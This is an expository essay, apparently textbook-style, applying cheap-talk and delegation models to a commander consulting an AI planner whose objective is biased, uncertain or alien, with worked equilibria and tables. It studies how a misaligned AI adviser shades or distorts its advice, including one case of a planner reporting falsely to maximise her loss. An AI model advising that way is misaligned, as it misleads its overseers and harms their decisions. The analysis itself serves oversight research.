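# Limits of biased-expert models when an AI adviser's objectives are unknown or alien

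## What do the standard models of a biased expert assume and conclude?

Economists model expert advice as a game between an adviser, called the sender, and a decision-maker, called the receiver. The sender knows a fact, called the *state*, that matters for the decision, and the receiver must act without knowing it. The sender sends a message, and the receiver reads it and chooses an action. The action affects both of them, but they may want different things from it. Messages are *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send, bind no one and cannot be verified. Economists mainly want to know how much of the sender's knowledge influences the decision under these conditions.

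The survey *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) traces the study of strategic communication to the philosopher David Lewis, who considered parties who want the same thing. In his example, the sexton of the Old North Church signals to Paul Revere by showing no lantern if the redcoats stay home, one if they come by land and two if they come by sea. Both men gain only if Revere responds correctly, so the sexton has no reason to mislead him, and they need only an agreed code. Thomas Schelling had noted by 1960 that talk works quite differently between opponents. According to *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024), thinking about the cases in between led to the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), on which most later work builds. Economists and political scientists have since applied that model to legislative debate,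 credit ratings, stock reports and central-bank announcements, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for language models.

### The commander and the planner

Suppose a commander must decide what share of her reserve to commit to a sector under attack. An AI planner has reviewed the reconnaissance and supply data and knows what share is needed. The commander does not know, cannot audit the planner's reasoning, and receives only its message. She may lose the sector if she commits too little, and she will have nothing left for the rest of the front if she commits too much.

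The planner's objective does not quite match hers. Perhaps its designers scored it on how well engaged sectors held and gave no weight to troops kept back. Whatever the reason, its objective scores highest when she commits somewhat more than she would choose if she knew everything it knows. (That the planner "wants" an action is shorthand for this: its objective scores that action highest.)

Let $s$ be the share of the reserve that would be right to commit and $a$ the share the commander commits. Both parties at first consider every value of $s$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The commander's loss is $(a-s)^2$ and the planner's is $(a-s-b)^2$, so she wants $a=s$ and the planner wants $a=s+b$. For either of them, doubling the size of a miss quadruples the loss. Both parties know $b$, which is called the *bias*. In the running example $b=0.12$, so if the right share is half the reserve, the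 planner wants 62 percent. The model is one of *cheap talk* because neither loss depends directly on the message.

Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case, and it is simple enough to solve by hand. Crawford and Sobel proved their main result for a wider class of cases, in which both parties' ideal actions rise with the state and the adviser's ideal action is always higher than the decision-maker's.

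An *equilibrium* is a pair of rules, one giving the planner's message in each state and the other giving the commander's action after each message, such that neither party gains by changing its own rule. The lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007) split this into three conditions. In every state, the planner sends the message whose resulting action it likes best. After every message, the commander takes the best action given what she now believes about the state. She forms that belief by applying Bayes' rule to the planner's actual rule for sending messages. With squared losses, her best action is the average of the possible states, weighted by the probability she now assigns to each.

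### Why the exact number does not get through

If the commander believed the planner's reports of $s$ and acted on them, the planner at $s=0.50$ would report 0.62 and get the action it prefers. She knows the bias, so she could subtract 0.12 from each report, but then the planner would gain by reporting 0.74. She would then have to subtract 0.24, and the adjustments would never settle. The same problem arises with any code from which she can recover $s$ exactly, because the planner can send the message for a state 0.12 higher than the true one.

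So the planner's message has to be vague, and any two actions it can lead to in equilibrium must be at least $2b$ apart. Suppose the planner sometimes gets the commander to take an action $a$ and sometimes a larger action $a'$. At some state $s^*$ the planner is indifferent between the two. It prefers $a'$ at every higher state and $a$ at every lower one. When the commander takes $a$, she therefore knows that the state is at most $s^*$, so $a$ is also at most $s^*$. The planner's ideal action at $s^*$ is $s^*+b$, and since the planner is indifferent there, that point is midway between $a$ and $a'$. The midpoint is thus at least $b$ above $a$, so $a'$ is at least $2b$ above $a$.

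Actions in equilibrium therefore cannot be too close together. With $b=0.12$, they must be at least 0.24 apart, so at most five fit on the unit interval (the exact maximum is smaller, as the next calculation shows). Sobel and Wolitzky give the argument for general payoffs. It implies that every equilibrium divides the range of states into finitely many intervals, or cells, and that the adviser reveals only which cell the state is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

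### Where the cells begin and end

Let the boundaries be $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_N=1$. When the commander learns that the state lies between $t_{j-1}$ and $t_j$, and nothing more, she takes the midpoint of that cell:

$$a_j=\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2}.$$

Now consider the planner when the state sits exactly on the boundary $t_j$. It must be indifferent between the action for the cell below and the action for the cell above. If it preferred the upper one, it would also prefer it at states just under the boundary, and the boundary would be in the wrong place. Indifference under a squared loss means that the planner's ideal action is halfway between the two on offer:

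$$t_j+b=\frac{a_j+a_{j+1}}{2}.$$

Put the midpoints into this condition and the right-hand side becomes $(t_{j-1}+2t_j+t_{j+1})/4$. Multiply by four and rearrange:

$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b.$$

Each cell is $4b$ longer than the one below it. The cells lengthen because the planner leans toward commitment. A report that the sector needs little runs against the planner's interest, so it can be fairly precise. When the planner reports that the sector needs a lot, she has to read the report broadly, because that is what it would like her to believe.

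How many cells fit? If the first has length $\ell_1$, the lengths are $\ell_1$, $\ell_1+4b$, $\ell_1+8b$ and so on, and they must add up to 1:

$$N\ell_1+2bN(N-1)=1.$$

The first cell needs a positive length, so $N$ cells fit only if $N(N-1)<1/(2b)$. Solving for the largest whole number that satisfies this gives

$$N^*=\left\lceil -\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2}{b}}\;\right\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Hasani Balyani and colleagues set out the same algebra in full. A useful special case is $N=2$, the least that counts as communication at all. It requires $2<1/(2b)$, that is, $b<1/4$. A planner that wants a quarter of the reserve or more on top of the right share cannot tell the commander anything, even though the two agree that a worse attack calls for a larger commitment.

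### A bias of 0.12, worked through

For $b=0.12$ the limit $1/(2b)$ is about 4.17. Two cells are within the limit, since $2\times1=2$, but three exceed it, since $3\times2=6$. The first cell has length $(1-0.48)/2=0.26$ and the second has length $0.26+0.48=0.74$. The planner in effect has two messages. "Low" means that the right share is in $[0,\,0.26]$, and the commander responds by committing 0.13. "High" means that it is in $[0.26,\,1]$, and she commits 0.63.

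At the boundary the planner wants $0.26+0.12=0.38$, which is 0.25 away from either action, so it is indifferent between them, as it should be. At $s=0.20$ it wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it truthfully sends "low" out of self-interest. At $s=0.30$ it wants 0.42 and sends "high", and the commander puts in more than twice what the sector needs. She knows that this happens sometimes, but 0.63 is still her best choice when all she hears is "high".

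Her expected loss follows from the fact that a state spread evenly over a cell of length $\ell$ has variance $\ell^2/12$. Weight each cell by its probability, which is again $\ell$, and add:

$$\frac{0.26^3+0.74^3}{12}\approx0.0352.$$

If she ignored the planner, she would commit half the reserve every time, and her expected loss would be $1/12\approx0.0833$. The planner's advice removes more than half of that loss, even though it is biased and only one bit long. It cuts her root-mean-square miss from about 29 percent of the reserve to about 19 percent.

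The planner does less well out of its own bias than one might think. Its expected loss is hers plus $b^2$, or 0.0496. If it could somehow bind itself to reveal $s$ exactly, she would match the state and the planner would lose only $b^2=0.0144$. It has no way to bind itself, so both pay for the vagueness. (An adviser that can commit in advance to a rule for disclosing what it finds is playing another game, which economists call Bayesian persuasion.)

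### Which equilibrium?

The two-cell equilibrium is the most informative, but there is an equilibrium for every number of cells from 1 to $N^*$. The one-cell equilibrium is called *babbling*. The planner's messages are unrelated to the state, so the commander ignores them, and because she ignores them, the planner has no reason to make them informative. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, including the one with lanterns.

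Crawford and Sobel argued for selecting the equilibrium with the finest partition. Under their further assumptions, it is better for both parties than any other equilibrium, judged before the adviser learns the state. In the quadratic case, this is because both parties' losses move one for one with the uncertainty that remains after the message. That both parties prefer an equilibrium is not quite a reason to expect it, though, so later work looked for a stronger reason. Wolitzky describes a condition that Chen, Kartik and Sobel call "no incentive to separate". Under this condition, an equilibrium is plausible only if an adviser who sees the lowest state does not wish it could prove that the state is lowest. The reasoning is that an adviser known to exaggerate upward should be credible when it reports the lowest state.

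With $b=0.12$, the condition selects the informative equilibrium. At $s=0$ the planner wants 0.12. Under babbling it gets 0.50, so it would much rather prove that the state is zero and get 0, which is only 0.12 off. Under the two-cell equilibrium it gets 0.13, almost exactly what it wants, so it has no reason to prove the state. In the uniform-quadratic game, only the equilibrium with the most cells satisfies the condition. The argument still assumes that the two parties have reached an equilibrium, and as Blume and colleagues point out, equilibrium analysis alone does not explain whether or how they reach one.

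### Why listening cannot hurt, by her own lights

A Bayesian decision-maker, one who updates by Bayes' rule with a correct understanding of the adviser's strategy, never expects to lose by hearing a message that costs her nothing. The proof is short. Let $a_0$ be the action she would take without advice. After any message $m$ she may still take $a_0$, so the best action available to her satisfies

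$$\max_a E[u(a,s)\mid m]\;\ge\;E[u(a_0,s)\mid m],$$

where $u$ is her payoff. Now average both sides over the messages, using the probabilities she assigns to them. The right-hand side averages to $E[u(a_0,s)]$, which is what she expects without advice. The left-hand side is what she expects with it. Nothing in the argument depends on the adviser's motives, and it holds for a liar as much as for a friend, since she can always fall back on $a_0$.

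With squared losses, her gain from the advice equals the variance of the action she ends up taking, so she gains only if the advice changes what she does. In the example, she commits 0.13 with probability 0.26 and 0.63 with probability 0.74. The variance of her action is 0.0481, which equals the drop in her expected loss from 0.0833 to 0.0352.

The phrase "by her own lights" matters because the averages use her probabilities, including her beliefs about how the planner picks its messages. Suppose she believes the planner is perfectly honest, but its real objective is to make her loss as large as possible. It will report 1 whenever $s$ is below a half and 0 whenever $s$ is above. She expects a loss of zero, but her actual expected loss is $7/12$, or about 0.583, which is seven times what it would be if she ignored the planner. This is consistent with the theorem, because she did expect to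 gain.

A commander who knows that the planner is her direct opponent is safe, though she learns nothing useful. When one party's payoff is exactly the negative of the other's, every equilibrium gives both the same payoffs as babbling. She can do no worse than that because she can ignore the message, and no better because the planner can send the same message at every state. That message draws one fixed action from her, and no fixed action beats $a_0$ on average. Sobel states the general condition behind this. A decision-maker can learn a state from an adviser only if there is some other action that both of them like less at that state than the one she would take on learning it. Otherwise the adviser has nothing to lose by hiding the state.

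### Letting the planner decide

The commander's other option is *delegation*, in which the planner picks the action itself. It uses everything it knows and always chooses $s+b$, so its bias gives the commander a fixed loss of $b^2=0.0144$. That is well under half the 0.0352 she loses when she asks for advice, and about a sixth of the 0.0833 she loses when she acts alone.

| Bias $b$ | Most cells possible | Loss when she asks | Loss when she delegates | Loss when she acts alone |
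|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0833 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0833 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 | 0.0833 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

Delegation wins in every row down to $b=0.25$, and this is no accident of the values chosen. Add up the cubes of the cell lengths for a general $N$ and the loss from asking comes to

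$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

With two or more cells, $(N^2-1)/3$ is at least 1, so the second term is at least $b^2$. The first term is positive, so the sum exceeds $b^2$. Whenever the planner can tell her anything at all, she therefore does better to let it decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with it as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the uniform-quadratic game, delegation beats acting alone as long as $b$ is below $1/\sqrt{12}\approx0.289$, the standard deviation of the state. When $b$ is between 0.25 and 0.289, she learns nothing from the planner's talk but still does better to delegate than to act alone.

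The figure of 0.0144 depends on letting the planner choose up to 1.12 times the reserve, as the textbook game does by allowing any real number as an action. If the planner can commit no more than the whole reserve, the loss is 0.0132. The commander can reduce it to about 0.0121 by letting the planner choose any share up to 0.88. This ceiling binds when the state is between 0.76 and 1, and 0.88 is the right share on average over those states.

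Delegation works only if the commander commits to not overruling the planner. If the planner picks 0.62 and she can still change the order, she will infer that the right share is 0.50 and change it. The planner, expecting this, will distort its choice, and the two are back to cheap talk. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) notes that when states and actions both vary continuously, any misalignment gives the principal a reason to override, so she cannot get the delegation outcome by asking for a recommendation. Dessein finds that keeping partial control through a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme. Delegation also avoids the problem of multiple equilibria, because asking for advice may end in babbling, while a planner that makes the decision itself does not need to coordinate with the commander.

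The result is well known, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the commander can finely adjust how much of the reserve to commit. If she could only commit all of it or none, a planner with a bias of 0.12 would recommend committing whenever $s$ is above 0.38. Given that recommendation, she would estimate the need at 0.69 and commit the reserve. Given the opposite recommendation, she would estimate the need at 0.19 and hold back. Asking the planner and delegating to the planner would therefore lead to the same decision. The second assumption is that the two parties communicate directly. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* puts a senior official with the opposite bias between a minister and a junior expert, and finds a range of misalignment in which delegation does strictly worse than communication. The official garbles the expert's report, which makes it safer for the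 expert to be candid.

### What each assumption does

The derivation used five assumptions, and it is worth seeing where each one went in.

The midpoints came from the *common prior*. The commander answers "high" with 0.63 because she regards all states between 0.26 and 1 as equally likely. The planner can foresee that answer because it starts from the same probabilities. If she had initially believed that large attacks are rare, she would answer "high" with a lower number, and the boundary that satisfies the indifference condition would be different.

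The standard models assume that *the bias is a single number, $b$, and that the principal knows it*. The bias enters only on the left-hand side of the boundary condition, but the later results all depend on it. Each cell is $4b$ longer than the one before, $b$ limits the number of cells, and the principal loses $b^2$ by delegating. Without a value for $b$, she cannot tell which states the expert would report as "high". Economists tend to keep this assumption when they relax the others. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops the prior over states and lets the bias vary with the state, along the line $b_0+\beta s$, but still assumes that the principal knows $b_0$ and $\beta$.

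Because the commander is *Bayesian*, the derivation could replace each message with the average of the states that produce it. The planner also gives up on exaggeration only because a Bayesian commander would see through it. If she took every number at face value, a planner with a bias of 0.12 would get exactly the outcome of delegation, even though she never decided to delegate.

The model assumes a *shared list of states and actions*, which is easy to overlook because the model expresses it as a line from 0 to 1. Both parties know every possible state and every action the commander could take, and they agree on the order. Without that agreement, "between $t_{j-1}$ and $t_j$" would have no meaning. The planner cannot mention a fourth kind of threat, or a use for the reserve that she had not thought of. The spacing of the states also matters. Wolitzky works an example in which the state can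 only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, honest reporting fails because at state 0 the planner gains by claiming 1/4. With a bias of 0.12 it holds, because claiming one step too many would put the commander's action 0.13 from the planner's ideal, against 0.12 for the truth. That planner would tell her the exact state, whereas on the continuous line it could send only "low" or "high".

A more complex environment can shift power from the decision-maker to the adviser. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study a version with many actions about which much is unknown, and find an equilibrium in which the decision-maker does exactly what the adviser would have done with full authority. In Crawford and Sobel's simple environment, by contrast, equilibrium outcomes are inefficient and favor the decision-maker. Some of the commander's protection in the worked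 example therefore comes from the simplicity of her problem.

The model's other assumptions depend on *common knowledge*, which means that each party knows the prior, the bias, the list and that the other is rational, knows that the other knows these things, and so on. The planner switches messages at 0.26 because it expects the commander to answer 0.13 or 0.63, and she gives those answers because she expects the switch at 0.26. Each expectation depends on the other, and neither party tests them because the game is played only once. The sexton and Revere could meet beforehand to agree on the lanterns, whereas the model assumes an equilibrium in which each party already correctly expects what the other will do.

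The models also assume that the planner knows $s$ exactly and that the commander knows it does, a condition so basic that most treatments state it in passing.

### Four conclusions

Within these assumptions the theory delivers four conclusions about taking advice from an interested expert.

1. Advice is coarse but informative when the bias is small. In the uniform-quadratic game, "small" means below a quarter of the range of states.
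2. Closer interests give better advice. As $b$ falls the cells multiply, and the commander's expected loss in the most informative equilibrium falls with it.
3. Listening cannot lower a Bayesian's expected payoff, by her own lights. This is the most general of the four, since it needs neither the uniform prior nor the quadratic loss, nor any limit on the bias.
4. With a small bias, delegating beats asking. It does so in the uniform-quadratic game whenever asking would yield any information at all.

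## What changes if the size of the bias is unknown?

The commander in the running example knows that the planner leans 0.12 toward commitment. More realistically, she knows only that some planners lean that way and others do not. Suppose $b$ is still a single number, but only the planner knows its value. The commander knows how likely each value is, and the planner knows these probabilities too. Everything else stays as before.

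### Exact bad news, vague good news

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study an investor who cannot tell whether a financial analyst's incentives match her own. They find that any such doubt makes full revelation impossible, and that coarse ratings like those brokerages use arise in equilibrium. Under certain conditions, an analyst with aligned incentives can credibly report bad news, but such an analyst can never credibly report good news. For the commander, "bad news" is a report that the sector needs little, which is what a biased planner would least like to report.

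Suppose the planner's bias is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. A planner with a bias of 1 would like her to commit the whole reserve or more in every state, so it would always report 1 if she took reports at face value. Almost every report of 1 would then come from a biased planner, and her best response would be to commit about half the reserve. The biased planner would then switch to the highest report she still believed, perhaps 0.99, and she could no longer take that report at face value either.

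This stops at some cutoff $c$. Below $c$, an aligned planner reports the exact share and she believes it. Above $c$, an aligned planner says only "high", and a biased planner says "high" in every state. Her answer to "high" has to be $c$ itself. If it were larger, an aligned planner just above the cutoff would rather report a number slightly below it, and if it were smaller, the biased planner would rather do so. Write $\varepsilon$ for the probability that the planner is biased. The average state behind the word "high" must then equal $c$:

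$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1-c^2}{2}+\varepsilon\cdot\frac12}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-c)+\varepsilon}=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the cutoff is 0.76. An aligned planner that finds a need of 0.30 can report it and get 0.30. If it finds a need of 0.95, it gets only 0.76, and arguing for more doesn't help, because a biased planner would make the same argument. The cutoff rises slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, reaching only 0.91 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The commander's expected loss is $\varepsilon/\big(3(1+\sqrt{\varepsilon})^2\big)$, which is 0.0192 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, compared with 0.0833 if she acts alone.

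A planner with a bias of 1 leaves the low reports alone because it never wants a small action. A less biased planner sometimes does want one, and it spoils more of the scale. Suppose she believed exact reports throughout some range of states above $b$. At state $s-b$ the biased planner's ideal action is $s$, so it would report $s$. Reports of $s$ would then come from a mixture of $s$ and $s-b$, and she would be wrong to answer them with $s$. No such range can exist, so the upper part of the scale has to break up into categories. If the bias is 0 or 0.24 with equal probability, one equilibrium looks like this:

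| Message | Aligned planner sends it when $s$ is | Biased planner sends it when $s$ is | Commander commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact share | below 0.216 | (never) | that share |
| "Moderate" | 0.216 to 0.430 | below 0.190 | 0.216 |
| "High" | above 0.430 | above 0.190 | 0.645 |

When the planner says "moderate", the commander gives the sector the lowest share an aligned planner could mean by that word, because a biased planner also says "moderate" when the sector needs almost nothing.

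Some evidence suggests that investors reason this way. In *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, Blanes i Vidal (2003) derives an equilibrium in which investors react more to bad news than to good, and the gap widens the more they distrust the analyst. A large database of earnings forecasts supports both predictions.

These examples allow for a planner with exactly zero bias, which may be unrealistic, but something similar happens when the bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A planner that asks for a very small commitment must then have both a low state and a low bias, so the commander can trust it. In one equilibrium, the messages sort planners into infinitely many categories by the action they want. The top category covers every planner that wants more than about 0.32, and below it each category is about 4.8 times as wide as the next one down. The commander's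 largest actions are 0.52, 0.11 and 0.02. A planner with a *known* bias of 0.5, the average here, could tell her nothing. With the bias unknown, she learns something, but she receives the top message about 95% of the time, and her expected loss falls only from 0.0833 to 0.0752.

So the first of the four standard conclusions, that advice is coarse but informative when the bias is small, needs amending. When the size of the bias is unknown, advice can be exact in one direction and coarse in the other, and the possibility of a large bias does not make the planner's advice uninformative the way a large known bias would.

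### Why forced disclosure can hurt both sides

In the case just tabulated, making the planner reveal its bias would leave the commander worse off. If she knew the planner was aligned, it would tell her the exact state and her loss would be zero. If she knew its bias was 0.24, it could communicate very little and her expected loss would be 0.0784. Her average loss with disclosure would therefore be 0.0392, compared with 0.0355 when she does not know which planner she has. Disclosure would also raise the planner's own expected loss, averaged over the two types, from 0.049 to 0.068.

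*When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) compares mandatory disclosure with a game in which the adviser can reveal its bias only through cheap talk, and finds many settings in which both parties do better without the disclosure rule. Concealment lets the more biased type communicate more precisely, because the commander discounts its messages less than she would if she knew its type. This usually leaves the aligned planner worse off. In the example, concealment raises the commander's loss with an aligned planner from 0 to 0.0215 and lowers her loss with a biased one from 0.0784 to 0.0496.

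When the possible biases point in opposite directions, even the less biased type may gain from concealment. Suppose the planner leans 0.12 toward commitment or 0.12 toward holding back, with equal probability. There is now an equilibrium in which the planner names the action it wants, within the range 0.12 to 0.88, and the commander takes that action. A request for 0.50 comes from an upward-leaning planner at 0.38 or a downward-leaning one at 0.62. The two cases are equally likely and average 0.50, so the commander has no reason to adjust. An upward-leaning planner that wants more than 0.88 asks for 0.88, which is right on average, as was the ceiling on delegation at the same bias.

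Her expected loss in this equilibrium is $b^2-\tfrac43 b^3$, or 0.0121. If the planner had to disclose the direction of its bias, they would return to the two-cell equilibrium, where her loss is 0.0352. The planner's loss would also rise, from 0.0046 to 0.0496. A known bias of 0.30 permits only babbling, so with biases of plus or minus 0.30, her loss would be 0.0833 under disclosure, compared with 0.0540 under concealment. Li and Madarasz likewise identify contexts in which mandatory disclosure prevents any meaningful communication.

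The cancellation is exact only if the two directions are equally likely. Li finds in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* that when the direction of the bias is unknown, disclosure never benefits either party, and that the decision-maker does better as the distribution becomes more balanced and as the bias gets smaller.

Disclosure does help in some cases. In the earlier example, the planner's adviser has a bias of 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise. If the adviser had to disclose its bias, the planner would get perfect advice nine times in ten and no useful advice the tenth time, for an expected loss of 0.0083. That is less than half the 0.0192 she loses when she doesn't know the bias. When the biased type is rare and extreme, its advice conveys little information even if she can't identify it, and the possibility of facing it mostly makes the aligned type's advice less informative.

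The case against disclosing the adviser's bias also changes when the adviser can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, study such an adviser, which may also know nothing. Disclosure helps by putting pressure on an informed adviser to speak. But it also leads the decision-maker to read silence from an adviser she knows is biased as concealment, so she overreacts when the adviser had nothing to report. They find that disclosure hurts her when the bias is small and the adviser is unlikely to be informed, and helps her otherwise.

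The second standard conclusion, that closer interests give better advice, does not generally hold when the commander does not know the bias. She loses 0.0293 with a planner that leans 0.20 in an unknown direction, less than the 0.0352 she loses with one she knows leans 0.12 upward. The conclusion still holds for comparisons within one kind of uncertainty. For instance, in the equilibria above, she gains when the biased type becomes rarer or when two opposite biases both shrink.

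### Paid advisers in a laboratory

In the models so far, suspicion makes an aligned adviser's advice less precise, but the adviser has no reason to mislead. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, test a setting in which it does. An expert knows which of two projects, A or B, is good and recommends one to a client. The client can take either project or an outside option worth anything from $0 to $10, and only the client knows that option's value. The good project is worth $10 to the client and the bad one nothing. An unbiased expert earns $8 if the client takes either project, while a biased expert earns $10 for A and $5 for B. Neither earns anything if the client takes the outside option, so even the "unbiased" expert wants the client to choose a project, unlike Morgan and Stocken's aligned analyst.

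Suppose the client thinks an expert is equally likely to be biased or unbiased, biased experts always recommend A, and unbiased experts tell the truth. A recommendation of A is then right two times in three, and a recommendation of B is always right. The client will accept B more readily, so an unbiased expert has an incentive to recommend B even when A is better, which makes B less credible. At even odds, the client ends up learning nothing from recommendations unless some experts dislike lying.

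Chung and Harbaugh ran four sessions with 20 students each, half as experts and half as clients. Each session had four treatments of ten rounds, and the main analysis uses the last five rounds of each treatment. These are the results for the treatments that varied the expert's incentives:

| What the client knew | False claims for A | False claims for B | Clients accepting A | Clients accepting B |
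|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert is unbiased | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Expert is biased toward A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Either, at even odds | 56% by biased experts, 13% by unbiased | 19% by biased experts, 51% by unbiased | 52% | 72% |

Unbiased experts lied about five times as often in favor of B when clients were unsure of their incentives. They learned to do this over the rounds. Clients did not realize this, and under uncertainty they accepted B 72 percent of the time, when a risk-neutral client should have accepted it 66 percent of the time given how often experts actually lied. They made the opposite mistake with experts they knew to be biased, accepting A 45 percent of the time when 68 percent would have been best. Clients still gained from listening, averaging $27.42 across all treatments, compared with $20 for always taking the outside option and $30.06 for the best response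 to the lies they faced.

The evidence is stronger for experts than for clients. Chung and Harbaugh treat each session as one observation, so they have only four, and the drop in clients' acceptance of B was not statistically significant. Every group also went through the treatments in the same order, so practice may partly explain the rise in biased experts' lying from 41 to 56 percent. In an earlier experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, which Chung and Harbaugh discuss, advisers instead lied less when their bias was undisclosed, perhaps because disclosure made them feel free to exaggerate.

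### Delegating to a planner with an unknown bias

With a known bias, the commander did better to let the planner decide whenever it could tell her anything at all. Let the planner again choose any real number, including shares below 0 or above 1. It chooses $s+b$, she loses $b^2$, and her expected loss is

$$E[b^2]=(E[b])^2+\operatorname{Var}(b).$$

When the decision-maker delegates to an adviser whose bias is unknown, her expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. If the bias is known to be 0.1, she loses 0.01. If it is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, the average is still 0.1, but the variance adds 0.09, so her expected loss is 0.1. That is ten times as much, and more than the 0.0833 she loses when she acts alone.

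| Bias | Average bias | Loss when she asks | Loss when she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, known | 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0 (probability 0.9) or 1 (probability 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.0192 | 0.1000 |
| 0 or 0.24, equally likely | 0.12 | 0.0355 | 0.0288 |
| −0.12 or 0.12, equally likely | 0 | 0.0121 | 0.0144 |
| −0.30 or 0.30, equally likely | 0 | 0.0540 | 0.0900 |

The losses from asking are for the equilibria described above or, when the bias is known, for the most informative equilibrium. Delegating still beats asking when the bias is moderate and all on one side. It does worse than asking in the other three uncertain cases, including two with an average bias of zero. With a bias of 0 or 1, asking is better however small the chance of the biased type, because the loss from asking, $\varepsilon/\big(3(1+\sqrt{\varepsilon})^2\big)$, is always less than the loss from delegating, $\varepsilon$.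 Confining the planner to the actual reserve reduces the loss from delegating to $\varepsilon/3$, which is still more than the loss from asking. So the fourth conclusion, that delegating beats asking when the bias is small, does not hold if "small" means small on average or very likely to be small.

The variance matters because the planner knows its own bias and acts on it. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) studies a conflict of interest whose size depends on a fact that neither party knows when they talk, such as future demand. Communication then works exactly as it would if the bias were known and equal to its expected value. If the planner, like the commander, didn't know whether its bias was 0 or 1, it would aim for $s+0.1$, and her loss from delegating would again be 0.01.

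The expected loss from delegation is much larger when the distribution of the bias has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but still common enough to affect the average noticeably. Suppose the chance that the bias exceeds $x$ is $(0.04/x)^{1.5}$ for every $x$ above 0.04. The average bias is still 0.12, half of all planners have a bias below 0.064, and fewer than one in a hundred have a bias above 1. But the variance is infinite, and so is the expected loss. Biases up to 1 contribute only 0.019 to the expected loss, those up to 10 contribute 0.071, and those up to 100 contribute 0.235. The total grows without limit as larger biases are included.

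How much this should worry the commander depends on which troops the planner can commit. If it can commit only the reserve, a planner with an enormous bias commits all of it, and the commander's expected loss under this distribution stays below 0.022, still far better than acting alone. Her expected loss is infinite only if the planner can go beyond the decision she meant to delegate, for instance by drawing troops from other fronts. Taking advice carries no such risk by her own estimate, because she chooses the action herself and never expects to lose more than 0.0833.

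She can also delegate within limits. If she commits to letting the planner choose only among the actions that occur in an equilibrium with advice, it will choose the action its advice would have led to. With a bias of 0 or 1, the limit is a ceiling of 0.76, and her loss is 0.0192, the same as with advice. The best limited delegation is therefore never worse than asking for advice, but she needs to know the probabilities to set the limits.

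### Knowing the distribution

The third conclusion, that listening cannot make a Bayesian worse off in expectation, judged by her own beliefs, still holds. Its proof averages over everything the commander is unsure of, which now includes the planner's bias.

But those averages still use her own probabilities. Suppose she believes that one planner in ten is biased, and so chooses 0.76 when the planner reports "high". If the planner is in fact certain to be biased, she loses 0.151, nearly twice what she would lose by ignoring it. She has a fair margin for error, since she does worse than ignoring the planner only if the true chance of bias is above about 54 percent. With unlimited delegation she has almost no margin, because the break-even chance is one in twelve.

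All the results above, including those on disclosure, assume that both parties know the distribution of biases. An investor can form a rough idea of it from how brokerages pay their analysts and how other analysts have behaved. A commander with a new kind of planner has no comparable population to draw on, and would need the most experience to learn about the tail of the distribution, which determines whether unlimited delegation is justified. The distributions considered here also include only planners who, however biased, want a larger commitment when the sector needs more. This excludes any adviser that does not care about the state at all.

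## What if the adviser's goals have nothing to do with the decision-maker's?

Suppose the planner's objective is unrelated to the commander's problem. Perhaps a training fault left it scoring plans by how many vehicles move at night. Economists say that an adviser has a *state-independent preference* when it ranks the decision-maker's actions the same way in every state. A slightly wider definition is more useful for the commander. An objective is *alien* to her if learning the state would not change her forecast of which actions the planner prefers. Such a planner may still care about the state, as long as its reasons are no more likely to favor a large commitment when the sector needs one than when it doesn't.

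With a single reserve and a planner that always prefers more, the only outcome is babbling. If two messages led to different commitments, the planner would send the one that led to the larger commitment, whatever the sector needed. At least in theory, though, some advisers without a stake in the truth can be informative.

### The rotating line

Give the commander two sectors, each with its own reserve. The right shares are $s_1$ and $s_2$, independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Her loss is the sum of the two squared misses. Acting alone, she commits half of each reserve and expects to lose $1/6\approx0.1667$. The planner's payoff is

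$$u(a)=a_1+x\,a_2,$$

where $x$ is the value it places on commitment in the second sector relative to the first. The state does not appear in the formula. For now, she knows $x$.

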